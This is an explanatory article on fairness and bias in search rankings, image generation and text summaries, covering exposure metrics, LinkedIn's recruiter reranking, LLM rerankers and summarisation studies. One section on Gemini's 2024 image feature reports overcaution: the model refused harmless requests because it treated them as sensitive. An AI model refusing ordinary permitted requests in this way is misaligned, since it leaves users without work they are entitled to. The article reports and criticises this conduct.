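A high correlation shows that people get the order right, but they can still be wrong about how large the figures are. If women hold 20%, 40% and 60% of the jobs in three occupations and someone guesses 10%, 20% and 30%, the correlation is perfect although every guess is half the true figure. Alice Eagly and Judith Hall found a milder version of this in gender stereotypes. People were better at judging which gender scored higher on a trait than at judging by how much, and they overestimated some differences and underestimated others, according to PsyPost's *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude*. Jussim himself names two exceptions to the accuracy of stereotypes. Beliefs about national character often don't match personality test results, and people tend to exaggerate the differences between political parties' supporters.

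Bian and Cimpian object that these studies measure the wrong kind of belief. "Fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" is a statistical belief, while "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" is what they call a generic one, about the category as a whole. People accept the generic statement although so few mosquitoes carry the virus. They reject "books are paperbacks" although most books are. Bian and Cimpian's argument runs roughly as follows:

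1. Whether people accept a generic statement depends only loosely on how many members of the group have the trait.
2. If stereotypes are generic beliefs, accurate estimates of percentages therefore don't show that stereotypes are accurate.
3. If stereotypes are statistical beliefs, they may well be accurate, but people rely more on generic beliefs when they judge individuals.
4. Either way, there is reason to doubt that people's everyday judgements of others are accurate.

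For the third step, they cite an experiment on what people expect of an unfamiliar member of a category. Generic beliefs predicted these expectations better than estimated percentages did, with an effect 53% larger. They also note that most people who hear an unfamiliar generic statement assume it holds for more than 90% of the category.

Jussim replies that they have no data on how many stereotypes are generic. He also says that people can accept a generic statement without thinking it holds in every case, as he does when he agrees that "Alaska is cold" while knowing that Juneau has warm days. Finally, he argues that if people had little statistical understanding of groups, their estimates would be almost unrelated to the real figures, and they aren't.

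This last reply answers a stronger claim than Bian and Cimpian's argument requires. They accept that people can often report the statistics, but argue that knowing them influences people less than it should. Someone could estimate correctly that 27% of chief executives are women, still agree that "CEOs are men", and be surprised when the next one they meet is a woman. Jussim's evidence is strong for estimates of percentages, but it doesn't justify writing "CEOs are men" in a summary, because that sentence gives no percentage and may lead a reader who knows little about the subject to imagine one above 90%.

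Even this debate covers only beliefs that researchers can check, and age is one of the easiest to check. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, call it an "objective anchor" because people have a birth date and the census records workers' ages. The census shows no systematic age difference between working women and men in the US, but the pictures and videos they collected consistently showed women as younger. In sales, for example, women were older than men in every census year they examined, but younger in Google's images. They could make this comparison only for whole industries, because census data giving both age and gender don't exist for single occupations.

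Researchers still disagree about how to measure intelligence, so they can't easily agree on whether a belief about it is accurate. Guilbeault and colleagues point out that there is no well-defined fact to compare with the belief that one group is superior to another. An auditor can therefore check how many chief executives in a set of pictures are women and how old they look, but if the pictures also suggest that men are better leaders, the auditor can't use a census to measure how inaccurate that is.

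### Gemini's historical images

In early February 2024, Google began letting users of its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people, but it paused the feature within three weeks. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) describes public outrage over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over Gemini's apparent refusal to generate pictures of white people.

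Raghavan gives two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive. In his view, a request for someone walking a dog should usually produce a variety of people, while a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should produce what the user asked for.

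Google applied a baseline drawn from its present-day users to questions about the past. Variety does no harm in pictures of dog walkers, because people of every ethnicity walk dogs and the user hasn't asked about particular people. But the historical record shows that almost no German soldiers of the 1940s were Black, so a single picture of a Black soldier is enough to mislead. A set of pictures of chief executives can mislead only if the proportions are wrong.

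Raghavan's distinction handles clear cases well, but many requests allow some variety and also have a factual answer. A few women practised medicine in Victorian Britain, so a picture of a female Victorian doctor is defensible, but a set of four pictures showing only women would misrepresent the profession. A plain request for "a CEO" should also produce varied pictures, but a designer still has to decide whether women should appear in 27% of them, half, or some other share.

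## How ranking divides attention between groups

The attention a group gets depends on where its members appear in the results as well as on how many appear. Suppose 27 of a search engine's top 100 pictures for "CEO" show women, which matches the workforce baseline exactly. If those pictures take positions 74 to 100, hardly anyone will scroll far enough to see them.

The top results get most of the clicks. Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation*, cite an estimate that the first result on Google receives about 30% of all clicks and the first page about 90%. Clicks alone don't prove position bias, because the first result may simply be the best one. Researchers have to change the order of the results to tell whether people click a result for its position or its quality.

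For *In Google we trust* (2007), Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues changed the order of Google's results and tracked college students' eye movements. According to a later eye-tracking study, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, three groups of students each worked on ten search tasks. One group saw the results in their original order, another saw the top two swapped, and a third saw the whole page in reverse. Students strongly favoured links near the top, even when the text under those links was less relevant. They looked more carefully when the order was worse, but not carefully enough to make up for it.

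In *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, Guan and Cutrell (2007) varied the position of the result people needed. When it was low on the first page, people searched for longer and found it less often, especially if they were looking for information rather than a particular website. Both experiments are almost twenty years old, and the title of the later study suggests that trust in Google's ordering has since weakened but not disappeared.

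### A small gap in relevance, a large gap in exposure

To compare groups, researchers turn positions into numbers. An item's exposure is the attention it can expect to receive given its position, and a common assumption is:

exposure at position j = 1 / log₂(1 + j)

The first position then has an exposure of 1, the third has 1/2 and the seventh has 1/3. A group's exposure is the average exposure of its members.

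Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, imagine a website that shows employers six applicants for a software engineering job. An applicant's relevance is the share of employers making this search who would find that applicant relevant, so 0.77 means that 77% would. The site sorts the applicants by relevance, which puts the three men above the three women.

| Position | Applicant | Relevance | Exposure |
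|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man A | 0.80 | 1 / log₂ 2 = 1 / 1.00 = 1.00 |
| 2 | Man B | 0.79 | 1 / log₂ 3 = 1 / 1.58 = 0.63 |
| 3 | Man C | 0.78 | 1 / log₂ 4 = 1 / 2.00 = 0.50 |
| 4 | Woman D | 0.77 | 1 / log₂ 5 = 1 / 2.32 = 0.43 |
| 5 | Woman E | 0.76 | 1 / log₂ 6 = 1 / 2.58 = 0.39 |
| 6 | Woman F | 0.75 | 1 / log₂ 7 = 1 / 2.81 = 0.36 |

The averages are:

- Men's mean relevance: (0.80 + 0.79 + 0.78) ÷ 3 = 0.79
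- Women's mean relevance: (0.77 + 0.76 + 0.75) ÷ 3 = 0.76
- Men's mean exposure: (1.00 + 0.63 + 0.50) ÷ 3 = 0.71
- Women's mean exposure: (0.43 + 0.39 + 0.36) ÷ 3 = 0.39

The ranking turns a 0.03 gap in relevance into a 0.32 gap in exposure. The women are about 4% less relevant than the men but get about 45% less exposure. (Singh and Joachims put this at 30%, which is closer to the 29-point gap between the groups' shares of total attention, 64% and 36%.) Even the small gap in relevance may not reflect the women's abilities, since it could come from bias against women among 3% of employers.

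The site sorts items by their probability of being relevant, which has been standard practice in search engineering for decades. This puts the most relevant material where users are most likely to look. But when two people are almost equally relevant, one must still be ranked above the other.

The same principle can exaggerate a stereotype in image search. Suppose 73% of the people who search for "CEO" want a picture of a man and 27% want a picture of a woman, matching the shares of men and women among US CEOs in 2012. Every picture of a man then has a relevance of 0.73 and every picture of a woman 0.27, so sorting by relevance puts all the men first. If the source pool contains at least 100 pictures of men, the top 100 will include no women, even though nobody in the example is prejudiced.

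However, the 45% gap in exposure depends on how quickly attention is assumed to fall down the list. Sapiezynski and colleagues think the usual formula makes it fall too slowly. On a list of 100 results, the formula gives the last eight together more attention than the first result. If each position instead got half the attention of the one above it, the women in the example would have an eighth of the men's exposure. But Sapiezynski and colleagues also expect people to read all of a short list, and an employer who reads all six profiles gives both groups the same attention.

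Changing the assumption about attention can even reverse which group appears to be favored. Suppose a ranking lists one man, then three women, then two men. By the logarithmic formula, the men do slightly better, with a mean exposure of 0.58 against 0.52. But if employers read only the first three profiles, two thirds of their attention goes to women. When Sapiezynski and colleagues applied different attention curves to data from a CV search engine, a dating service and Google, their conclusions about whether the rankings were biased, and in which direction, differed greatly from curve to curve.

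### What a fair order would be

Researchers have proposed several standards for a fair ranking, and the six applicants show how they conflict.

One standard requires a minimum share of a group in every prefix of the list, meaning the first two results, the first three, and so on. This matters because recruiters stop reading at different points. In *FA\*IR*, Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017) found that a search for "economist" on the job platform XING returned 10% women in the top 10 but 27% in the top 40. Their test compares each prefix with a series of coin tosses. If the minimum share is one half, three men in a row would come up by chance one time in eight, which is too common to reject at their 10% threshold. Four men in a row would come up one time in sixteen, which is rare enough to reject, so the first four results must include at least one woman.

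The original order of the six applicants has a woman in fourth place and therefore passes, although the women get 45% less exposure. If the required share rises to 60%, the list needs a woman by position three and a second by position five. Placing the best available applicant wherever the rule allows gives man, man, woman, man, woman, woman. The women's mean exposure rises only from 0.39 to 0.41. (These figures leave out Zehlike and colleagues' correction for running several tests at once, which makes the rule more lenient.)

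A stricter standard is equal exposure for both groups, which no fixed order of the six applicants achieves. Even if men and women alternate, the group that goes first has a mean exposure of 0.63 and the other 0.47. Singh and Joachims therefore let the order vary between users. Their method calculates how often each applicant should appear at each position to give users the most relevant results while meeting the fairness requirement. It then draws an order for each user. For the six applicants, half of the employers see an alternating list that starts with a man, and half see one that starts with a woman. Both groups then have a mean exposure of 0.55, and the quality of the ranking falls by only about 0.4%.

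The loss is this small because the applicants are nearly equal in relevance. Singh and Joachims also consider a list in which the men have relevances of 0.80 and above and the women have relevances of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Equal exposure would still require the same alternating lists, and every second profile would be useless to almost every employer.

Exposure proportional to relevance avoids this. For the original six, it requires that

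men's mean exposure ÷ 0.79 = women's mean exposure ÷ 0.76

The two means have to add up to 1.10 because the positions don't change, so the men should get 0.56 and the women 0.54. The site could do this by putting a man first for 57% of employers instead of half. Proportional exposure is therefore close to equal exposure when the groups have similar relevance, and further from it when their relevance differs more. Proportional exposure can also be impossible. The bottom three positions have 55% of the exposure of the top three, so women with a relevance of 0.02 would get more than their proportional share even if they always came last.

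All of these standards deal with groups, and they can leave individuals badly off. In the alternating lists, woman D always comes first or second and has an average exposure of 0.82. Woman F always comes fifth or sixth and gets 0.37, although her relevance is only 0.02 lower. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, want each person's attention to be proportional to that person's relevance. Since no single ranking can achieve this, they add up attention and relevance over a series of rankings:

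total attention received ÷ total relevance = the same number for everyone

For each new search, the system picks the order that brings people's accumulated attention closest to their accumulated relevance, without letting the quality of the list fall below a set level. If the six applicants rotated so that each spent equal time in every position, each would get an average attention of 0.55. This is close to the shares proportional to their relevance, which run from 0.57 for man A to 0.53 for woman F. But the rotation sometimes puts the least relevant applicant first, which lowers the quality of that list. If the system may not lower the quality of any list, it can only swap people whose relevance is exactly equal.

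The table compares the options. M and W stand for a man and a woman, in order from the top.

| Ranking | Men's mean exposure | Women's mean exposure | Standard it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| M M M W W W | 0.71 | 0.39 | Minimum share of 50% in every prefix |
| M M W M W W | 0.69 | 0.41 | Minimum share of 60% in every prefix |
| Alternating, man first for half of employers | 0.55 | 0.55 | Equal group exposure |
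| Alternating, man first for 57% | 0.56 | 0.54 | Group exposure proportional to relevance |
| Everyone rotates through all positions | 0.55 | 0.55 | Equal group exposure; nearly proportional for each individual |

Averaging attention over many searches suits job applicants, who get attention from many employers. It helps less when a reader searches once and sees one order, so it is a weaker protection if the concern is what people come to believe about a group.

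It also matters which searches go into the total. *What's in a Query* (2025) considers attention accumulated across different queries as they arrive. If a system counted attention from every query equally, it could offset a group's low ranking for "engineer" by placing its members at the top for "tax fraud".

The proportional standards also depend on accurate relevance scores. If a system learned these scores from the clicks of people who prefer male engineers, allocating exposure in proportion to the scores will preserve that preference. Biega and colleagues suggest giving everyone equal attention when there is reason to doubt the scores and no way to correct them.

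### Scoring a list against a target

Attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF) measures how closely the attention that a list gives to different groups matches a target. Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track*, used it to judge a competition between search systems. The systems had to find Wikipedia articles for volunteer editors to improve, and the organisers wanted articles about different groups to have a fair chance of being noticed. The score takes four steps:

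1. Give each position a weight for the attention it receives. The competition used 1 / log₂ of the position, with the first two positions both set to 1.
2. Add up the weights of each group's articles and divide by the total, which gives the distribution of attention, d.
3. Choose a target distribution, t. The organisers averaged the mix of groups among the relevant articles with world population shares for location, or with equal shares for gender.
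4. Calculate AWRF = 1 − JS(d, t).

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If m is the midpoint between d and t, then

JS(d, t) = ½ Σ d log₂(d / m) + ½ Σ t log₂(t / m)

where the sums run over the groups. A perfect AWRF is therefore 1.

The scores are easy to misread. With these weights, women get a third of the attention in the original order of the six applicants. Against a target of one half, that order scores about 0.98, which looks close to the perfect score of 1, but a list with no women would still score 0.69.

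Scores can look very poor when there are many groups. The competition combined characteristics such as gender, location, occupation and the age of the topic, which produced more than 11 million combinations. Even a list of 500 articles can cover only a tiny fraction of these. The competing systems scored between 0.44 and 0.52 on AWRF, though some had reordered their results specifically to match a target. An AWRF of 0.5 doesn't mean that a list is half fair, and two scores are comparable only if they use the same groups and target.

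### LinkedIn's recruiter search

LinkedIn added a fairness rule to its Recruiter search years before language-model rerankers became common. Recruiter lets employers search hundreds of millions of profiles, and a model orders the matching candidates by how likely they are to lead to a hire. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a step after this scoring that aimed to match the gender mix of the list to that of all candidates who met the recruiter's criteria. If 40% of those candidates were women, then women should make up about 40% of the results from the top of the list down to any point.

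The algorithm fills the list from the top. At each position, it checks whether a gender is about to fall below its target share, rounded down to a whole number of people. If so, it adds the highest-scoring remaining candidate of that gender. Otherwise, it adds the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any gender that has not yet reached its target share, rounded up.

LinkedIn tested the new ranking for three weeks in 2018 with hundreds of thousands of recruiters, showing it to a randomly chosen half. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. In the top 100 candidates, the gender that was worse off in a search went from about 77% of its target share, on average, to about 99%. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates answered positively changed by about 1% at most, which was not statistically significant. LinkedIn then introduced the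 new ranking for all Recruiter users.

This is good evidence that a company can change the mix of people in a ranking with little harm to its customers. It is weaker evidence that women benefited, because the message counts aren't broken down by gender. LinkedIn's standard also applies to each group's share of the people listed, not to its exposure. If the target for the six applicants were one half, LinkedIn's algorithm would alternate between men and women but put the man first in each pair, which would leave the women with 25% less exposure than the men. The gap shrinks as lists get longer.

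### Language-model rerankers

LinkedIn's engineers wrote a rule about gender into their system. Language-model rerankers usually have no such rule, so whether they affect the mix of groups depends on what they learned in training. A model that reasons about a document before scoring it might detect that a list covers only one country, or it might generate convincing-sounding reasons to rank familiar subjects higher.

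Samuel and colleagues designed their 2026 comparison of six rerankers to test this. They calculated AWRF, the group measure that hardly changed, on the Wikipedia articles from the 2022 competition. Three of the rerankers (Rank1, ReasonRank and Qwen3-Reranker) use reasoning, and the other three (MonoT5, RankZephyr and RankLLaMA) do not. ReasonRank and RankZephyr compare several documents at a time, while the others score each document separately. Each model reranked four starting lists, which came from BM25 with keywords, BM25 with rewritten queries, a retrieval model that compares meanings, and a combination of methods.

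A poor reranker might fail to diversify its results because it can't find enough relevant articles. To rule this out, Samuel and colleagues also built starting lists from the known correct answers, so each model had plenty of relevant articles to choose from. The table shows the scores for the top ten results.

| Model | Uses reasoning | Relevance | AWRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting list | – | 0.886 | 0.352 |
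| RankZephyr | No | 0.972 | 0.353 |
| RankLLaMA | No | 0.825 | 0.345 |
| MonoT5 | No | 1.000 | 0.345 |
| ReasonRank | Yes | 1.000 | 0.350 |
| Qwen3-Reranker | Yes | 0.923 | 0.350 |
| Rank1 | Yes | 0.996 | 0.348 |

Two of the models achieved perfect relevance, but their AWRF was slightly lower than that of the starting list. Neither near-perfect relevance nor reasoning made the results much fairer, probably because there were usually more than ten relevant articles for a query. Any ten of them would earn a perfect relevance score, and the models were not trained to identify which ten would give a better mix of groups.

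Samuel and colleagues tested statistically whether reranking left AWRF unchanged, but the result is less decisive than the steady scores make it seem. The test counted any difference below 0.05 as no difference, and all their AWRF scores fell within a range of about 0.02. There are also so many combined groups that AWRF may stay near 0.35 for almost any list of ten articles.

The scores for single characteristics vary more. MonoT5 and ReasonRank, which both had perfect relevance on the prepared lists, scored 0.90 and 0.93 for gender alone, but only 0.83 and 0.82 for the location of an article's subject. Every model scored lowest on location, perhaps because articles often don't mention it and the models are given only the text. Reasoning models did slightly better on some characteristics, but the differences were small and MonoT5 often did about as well.

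Ranking can leave the overall mix unchanged and still treat groups unequally. Earlier work by Wang and colleagues, cited by Samuel and colleagues, found that language models can show demographic bias when they rank. An average can hide such bias, as it hid the changes in the results for the sailing query.

Developers who want a different mix of groups probably have to design the ranking to produce it. *Towards FairRAG* (2026) tested several ways of ranking the documents that a language model uses to write an answer. Randomly varying the order of relevant documents left the protected group with little exposure, because this doesn't correct any bias in the relevance scores. Inserting a set number of the group's documents near the top helped more, although this method didn't account for their exact positions. The ranker that adjusted the relevance scores towards equal exposure came closest to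 parity. But equal exposure in the ranking doesn't guarantee equal representation in the answer, because the model can still write the answer without using every document it receives.

### Full exposure in a demeaning role

A group can receive its full share of attention and still be portrayed badly. The results Noble found for "black girls" demeaned Black girls and women but gave them plenty of exposure, all of it at the top of the page, so a measure of exposure would have shown little wrong.

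An auditor calculates AWRF from the group each item concerns and the item's position, so the metric doesn't account for how the item portrays the group. A picture of a female surgeon and a picture of a woman in a skimpy nurse's costume add the same amount to women's exposure if they appear at the same position. If the results for "hospital staff" alternated between male surgeons and female cleaners, with a man first for half of the users and a woman first for the other half, men and women would have equal exposure, but the page would still present a stereotype. Moving the cleaners higher would increase women's exposure and could make the stereotype more prominent.

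Rezk and colleagues use a broader definition, in which a fair ranking should include enough items from different groups, treat similar items consistently, and represent people properly. Exposure measures cover the first requirement and part of the second. Samuel and colleagues likewise warn that researchers who rely on AWRF alone could overlook the quality of representation.

Auditors can extend the measure by dividing groups by role. For example, they could count women shown as surgeons separately from women shown as cleaners and set a target for each. This would detect the problem with the hospital page, but people would have to code every picture, and the number of categories would grow quickly, making AWRF harder to interpret. Some portrayals, such as slurs, don't fit the method at all because there is no right share of attention to set as a target.

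## What summaries leave out

A reader can scroll down to an item that a search engine ranked low, but an opinion that a summary omits gets no exposure at all. Suppose a town council receives 100 comments on a plan to close a street to cars. Of these, 85 support the plan and 15 oppose it, and the council wants a summary of five sentences. The objectors' proportional share is

15 ÷ 100 × 5 = 0.75 of a sentence

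If the council summarizes the comments by copying some of them whole, the objectors get either a little more than their share of the summary or none of it. A summary made of five comments picked at random would leave them out about 44% of the time.

An extractive summary copies selected sentences from the sources. Many extractive methods score each sentence by how typical it is of the whole collection. LexRank, for example, links sentences that use similar words and gives higher scores to those with many links. Suppose that comments on the same side resemble each other and comments on opposite sides don't. Each of the 85 supporting comments would then resemble 84 others, while each of the 15 objections would resemble only 14. The five top-scoring comments would all support the plan, and a summary made from them would repeat much the same point.

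Some methods penalise repetition, which gives a minority a better chance of being included. For example, software might score each side's comments by the number of people on that side, and halve the side's score each time it picks one of them. With 85 supporters and 15 objectors, the supporters take the first three places with scores of 85, 42.5 and 21.25. Their score then falls to 10.6, below the objectors' 15, so the objectors take the fourth place and the supporters take the fifth. If only five people had objected, none of their comments would be picked for those five places.

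*Fair Summarization* (2024) notes that social groups on social media use different dialects. A summarization method that matches words could rate a comment in a minority dialect as atypical even if the comment makes the same point as the others.

An abstractive summary is new text, now usually written by a language model. It can mention the objectors in part of a sentence, such as "Most residents welcomed the plan, though some worried about deliveries." But a model that has learned to produce likely text may write "Residents welcomed the plan", since most comments support that. Omissions are also harder to trace when no sentence comes from a particular comment, and readers can't tell whether "some" means two people or forty.

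### How much space a minority should get

Researchers who study fair summaries mostly use the source pool as the baseline, so they leave aside whether the comments reflect the town.

*Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (Dash, Shandilya and colleagues, 2018) describes two simple standards for representing groups in a summary. Equal representation gives each group the same number of items, so two groups in a five-sentence summary would get two and a half sentences each. Equal shares can mislead readers about the actual split. Proportional representation avoids this by matching the actual split, but in a summary of five whole sentences, any group with a share below 10% is rounded down to zero.

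They also adapt a looser rule that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses to judge hiring. A group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. With four supporting comments and one objection, the rates are

- supporters: 4 ÷ 85 = 4.7%
- objectors: 1 ÷ 15 = 6.7%

The supporters' rate is only 71% of the objectors', so by this rule the summary is unfair to the majority. Leaving out the objection would make it unfair to the minority, so no selection of five comments satisfies the rule.

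In *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use 80% differently, calling a summary unfair if any group's share of it is less than 80% of that group's share of the sources. If objectors make up 15% of the sources and supporters 85%, the objectors need at least 12% of the summary and the supporters at least 68%. A summary with four comments for and one against therefore passes. This version also suits abstractive summaries better, because a model writing its own text can give the objectors 12% of the words.

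Coverage-based standards consider how well a summary reflects each comment. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) uses a version in which a comment's coverage is roughly the share of the summary's sentences that it supports. Suppose a summary has five sentences, four giving different reasons for a plan and one giving a reason against it, and each person gave exactly one of these reasons. Coverage is then 0.2 for both sides, so the summary counts as perfectly fair. If every supporter had given all four reasons, their coverage would be 0.8, and the same summary would look very unfair to the objectors. The result therefore depends on how much people wrote and how far they agreed, as well as on how many people there were.

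Voting theory offers another standard, justified representation, which theorists devised for electing committees. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, apply it to choosing k opinions on behalf of n people. If at least n ÷ k people all approve of some opinion, then at least one of them must approve of something in the selection. For the council's summary, the threshold is

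100 ÷ 5 = 20 people

The 15 objectors fall short, so the council may leave them out. With seven sentences the threshold drops to 14.3, and the objectors are guaranteed a sentence. This guarantee assumes that they agree with each other. If eight worry about deliveries and seven about the cost, and neither group approves of the other's objection, the council would need 13 sentences before the larger group was guaranteed one.

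The table shows how three possible summaries do, assuming that people approve of every comment on their own side and none on the other.

| Comments for and against | Closest to proportional | Closest to equal | Selection rates within 80% | Shares of summary within 80% | Justified representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| 4 and 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
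| 3 and 2 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Justified representation is a weak requirement because a couple of popular opinions can satisfy it, whatever the other selected opinions are. A stricter version, balanced justified representation, also requires each selected opinion to represent about the same number of people, here 20. Hafid and colleagues add a preference for opinions that differ from one another. They compared selection rules on data from Remesh, a platform where participants vote on each other's comments. No rule did best on every criterion, but theirs gave the best compromise between proportional representation and diversity when selecting only about one to five opinions.

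Some platforms instead select opinions that people who usually disagree with each other both approve of. They would favour the comment "Whatever happens, keep the playground open" if both sides liked it. Choosing such comments may help the two sides cooperate, but a summary made up of them would not show that anyone opposed the plan.

The council needs the proportions of people for and against the plan to know how popular it is. Covering every objection matters more for finding out what might go wrong, since a good objection is worth reading even if only one person raised it. A written summary can give the count and then list the objections.

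### Early tests on tweets and reviews

Dash and colleagues trace research on fairness in text summarisation to *Fairness of Extractive Text Summarization* (Shandilya, Ghosh and Ghosh, 2018), which showed that many existing methods did not represent groups fairly. Dash and colleagues tested eight extractive methods on three collections of tweets, about the allergy drug Claritin, the 2016 US election and the #MeToo movement. They first checked that the groups' tweets were of similar quality, for example by counting informative words, so that poor writing couldn't explain why a method left a group out. Human annotators also found that the groups mostly expressed different opinions.

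Each method summarized a collection by selecting 50 tweets. Men wrote 38% of the Claritin tweets and between 30% and 46% of those in the summaries. Women wrote 56% of the #MeToo tweets, and their share of the summaries ranged from 40% to 68%. Politically neutral tweets made up 7% of the election collection, so a proportional summary would include three or four, but three of the eight methods included one or none.

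Chance could explain some of these gaps. A random draw of 50 tweets typically misses a group's true share by about seven percentage points, which is enough to account for most of the Claritin results. The #MeToo results vary more than that, but the methods did not consistently favour one gender. LSA, which looks for patterns in how words occur together, under-represented men in the Claritin summary and women in the #MeToo one. This suggests that extractive methods are unreliable rather than systematically biased, but someone who reads only one summary may still get a skewed picture.

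Each group's share of the tweets in a summary also doesn't show which of the group's opinions were included. An earlier analysis of the Claritin tweets had found that women reported serious side effects, such as heart palpitations, that men did not. A summary could include many tweets by women and still leave out the palpitations.

Dash and colleagues also built three methods that enforce a chosen mix. The simplest summarises each group separately and combines the results. For the council, this would mean picking the four best supporting comments and the best objection. The methods produced summaries comparable in quality to those from existing methods, though *Fair Summarization* cites other work in which improving fairness sometimes lowered quality.

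Zhang and colleagues tested nine language models, including GPT-4, on abstractive summaries of tweets, reviews, debates and court hearings. Because these summaries contained new wording, the researchers had to estimate how much of each one reflected each group, for example by matching its words with those in the group's texts. About three quarters of GPT-4's summaries of Amazon reviews were unfair by the 80% rule, compared with 39% for Yelp reviews and 97% for Supreme Court hearings.

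The 97% figure sounds worse than it is because a summary fails if it under-represents even one group. In the court hearings, each of the three to ten speakers counted as a group, and the Amazon reviews had up to five groups, one for each star rating. GPT-3.5's summaries of the Claritin tweets under-represented men and women about equally often.

Human-written summaries weren't clearly fairer than GPT-3.5's. When Zhang and colleagues compared the two on Amazon and Yelp reviews, the human summaries were unfair more often under two of the three ways of matching text to groups, but slightly less often under the third. The fairness of GPT-3.5's summaries also varied with length. Of the lengths tested on the Claritin tweets, they were fairest at three sentences and least fair at one, which is a concern for search engines that answer a question in a single sentence.

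### Unusual opinions in large consultations

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) is a larger test, comparing how well 18 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4, summarise opinions for public consultations. For two of its questions, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions per question from people in the US. One asked whether the Trump administration's tariffs would have a positive or negative impact, and the other was "How has AI changed your life?" Each model summarised all 1,000 opinions on each question. A smaller model, trained on people's ratings of summaries, then scored from 0 to 1 how well the summary represented each opinion.

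The researchers defined minorities in two ways. The first definition covered participants who said their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. Every model represented these people less well than the other participants. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs but about 0.02 on AI.

The second definition used software to compare the opinions by meaning and pick out those that differed a lot from even the most similar ones. For the tariff question, the software compared positive, negative and neutral answers separately, so a minority opinion was an unusual argument and could come from either side. Most models represented these opinions less well too, with average gaps of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers picked the same number of opinions at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the size of the groups doesn't explain the result.

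The two definitions identified mostly different people, with an overlap of less than 10%. One person who described their opinion as a minority view said it was too early to know what the tariffs would do, which is not a rare opinion. The unusual responses included the idea that tariffs help restart conversations about race, and an account of using AI to brew kombucha.

Leaving out the kombucha seems reasonable if 1,000 answers have to fit into a short summary. Leaving out the tariff argument is harder to justify, since a policymaker might want to hear it precisely because few people would think of it. The gaps are modest on a scale from 0 to 1, and the scoring model may rate unusual wording lower whatever the summary contains. The gaps also don't show that models neglect any social group, because the minorities here are defined by their opinions. A group would be affected if its members more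 often held unusual views or reached common ones for unusual reasons.

More capable models didn't have much smaller gaps. Across all ten of the study's questions, this time with 300 opinions each, the average gap for unusual opinions was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model, from very small ones to the leading ones of 2025. Newer models may do better, but Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, still described preserving minority perspectives in summaries as a "non-trivial demand", citing the 2025 results and earlier work. They nevertheless favour using AI to support public deliberation, because it could let thousands of people take part, while a citizens' assembly has room for 50 to 200.

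### Training and prompting for fairer summaries

A system can be unfair in each summary without favouring any group overall. Suppose it summarises reviews of ten products, and five summaries give positive reviews 10 points too much coverage while the other five give them 10 points too little. The average error within a summary is 10 points, but the errors cancel out across all ten. If every summary instead favoured positive reviews by 2 points, each would be fairer, but the system would be consistently biased. Someone who reads one summary before buying a product should care more about the size of the error in that summary, while a regulator may care more about consistent bias.

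Li and colleagues trained language models to reduce both. Their method works as follows:

1. The model summarises a set of documents, and the software finds which group the summary covers too much and which too little.
2. The software removes some of the over-covered group's documents and has the model write a second summary. It then does the same with the under-covered group's documents to get a third.
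3. It picks the fairest and the least fair of the three summaries, and training makes the model more likely to write the first and less likely to write the second.
4. Examples that correct the model's recent overall bias count for more.

The tests used three fairly small models, with product reviews grouped by sentiment and tweets grouped by ideology or stance. A lower score means a smaller gap in coverage.

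| Model | Within a summary, before | After | Across summaries, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 5.14 | 4.53 | 1.30 | 0.50 |
| Mistral | 5.12 | 4.04 | 1.57 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 | 5.11 | 4.15 | 1.35 | 0.46 |

Training reduced the consistent bias across summaries by about 60% to 70%, but it reduced the error within a summary by only 12% to 21%, so single summaries remained nearly as lopsided as before. In a small human check of 30 pairs, annotators judged the new method's summary fairer in 18 cases and the summary from a more standard training method fairer in 9. The training didn't noticeably harm the summaries' fluency, relevance or accuracy.

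Most users can't retrain a model, but they can change its prompt. Zhang and colleagues added a definition of fairness to the prompt, which reduced GPT-3.5's rate of unfair summaries from 51% to 47% on the Claritin tweets and from 73% to 67% on the election tweets, but made almost no difference on Yelp reviews. Li and colleagues tried a prompting method based on that work, which improved fairness overall but clearly lowered the quality of the summaries from two of their three models.

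In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) prompted the model to count the positive and negative reviews and then write a balanced summary that reflects those numbers, so the user doesn't need to know them in advance. Psychologists have found that people reason better about "15 out of 100" than about abstract probabilities, and Huang and colleagues thought language models might have picked up the same tendency from human text.

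Used alone, the counting prompt slightly raised the rate of unfair summaries for three of the five models and reduced it for one. For the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, the rate rose from 57% to 62%. The prompt worked better when combined with an instruction to think step by step, which lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate from 55% to 51%. Counting may help a model that can do it accurately, but about half of the summaries were still unfair.

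### The same care record for a man and a woman

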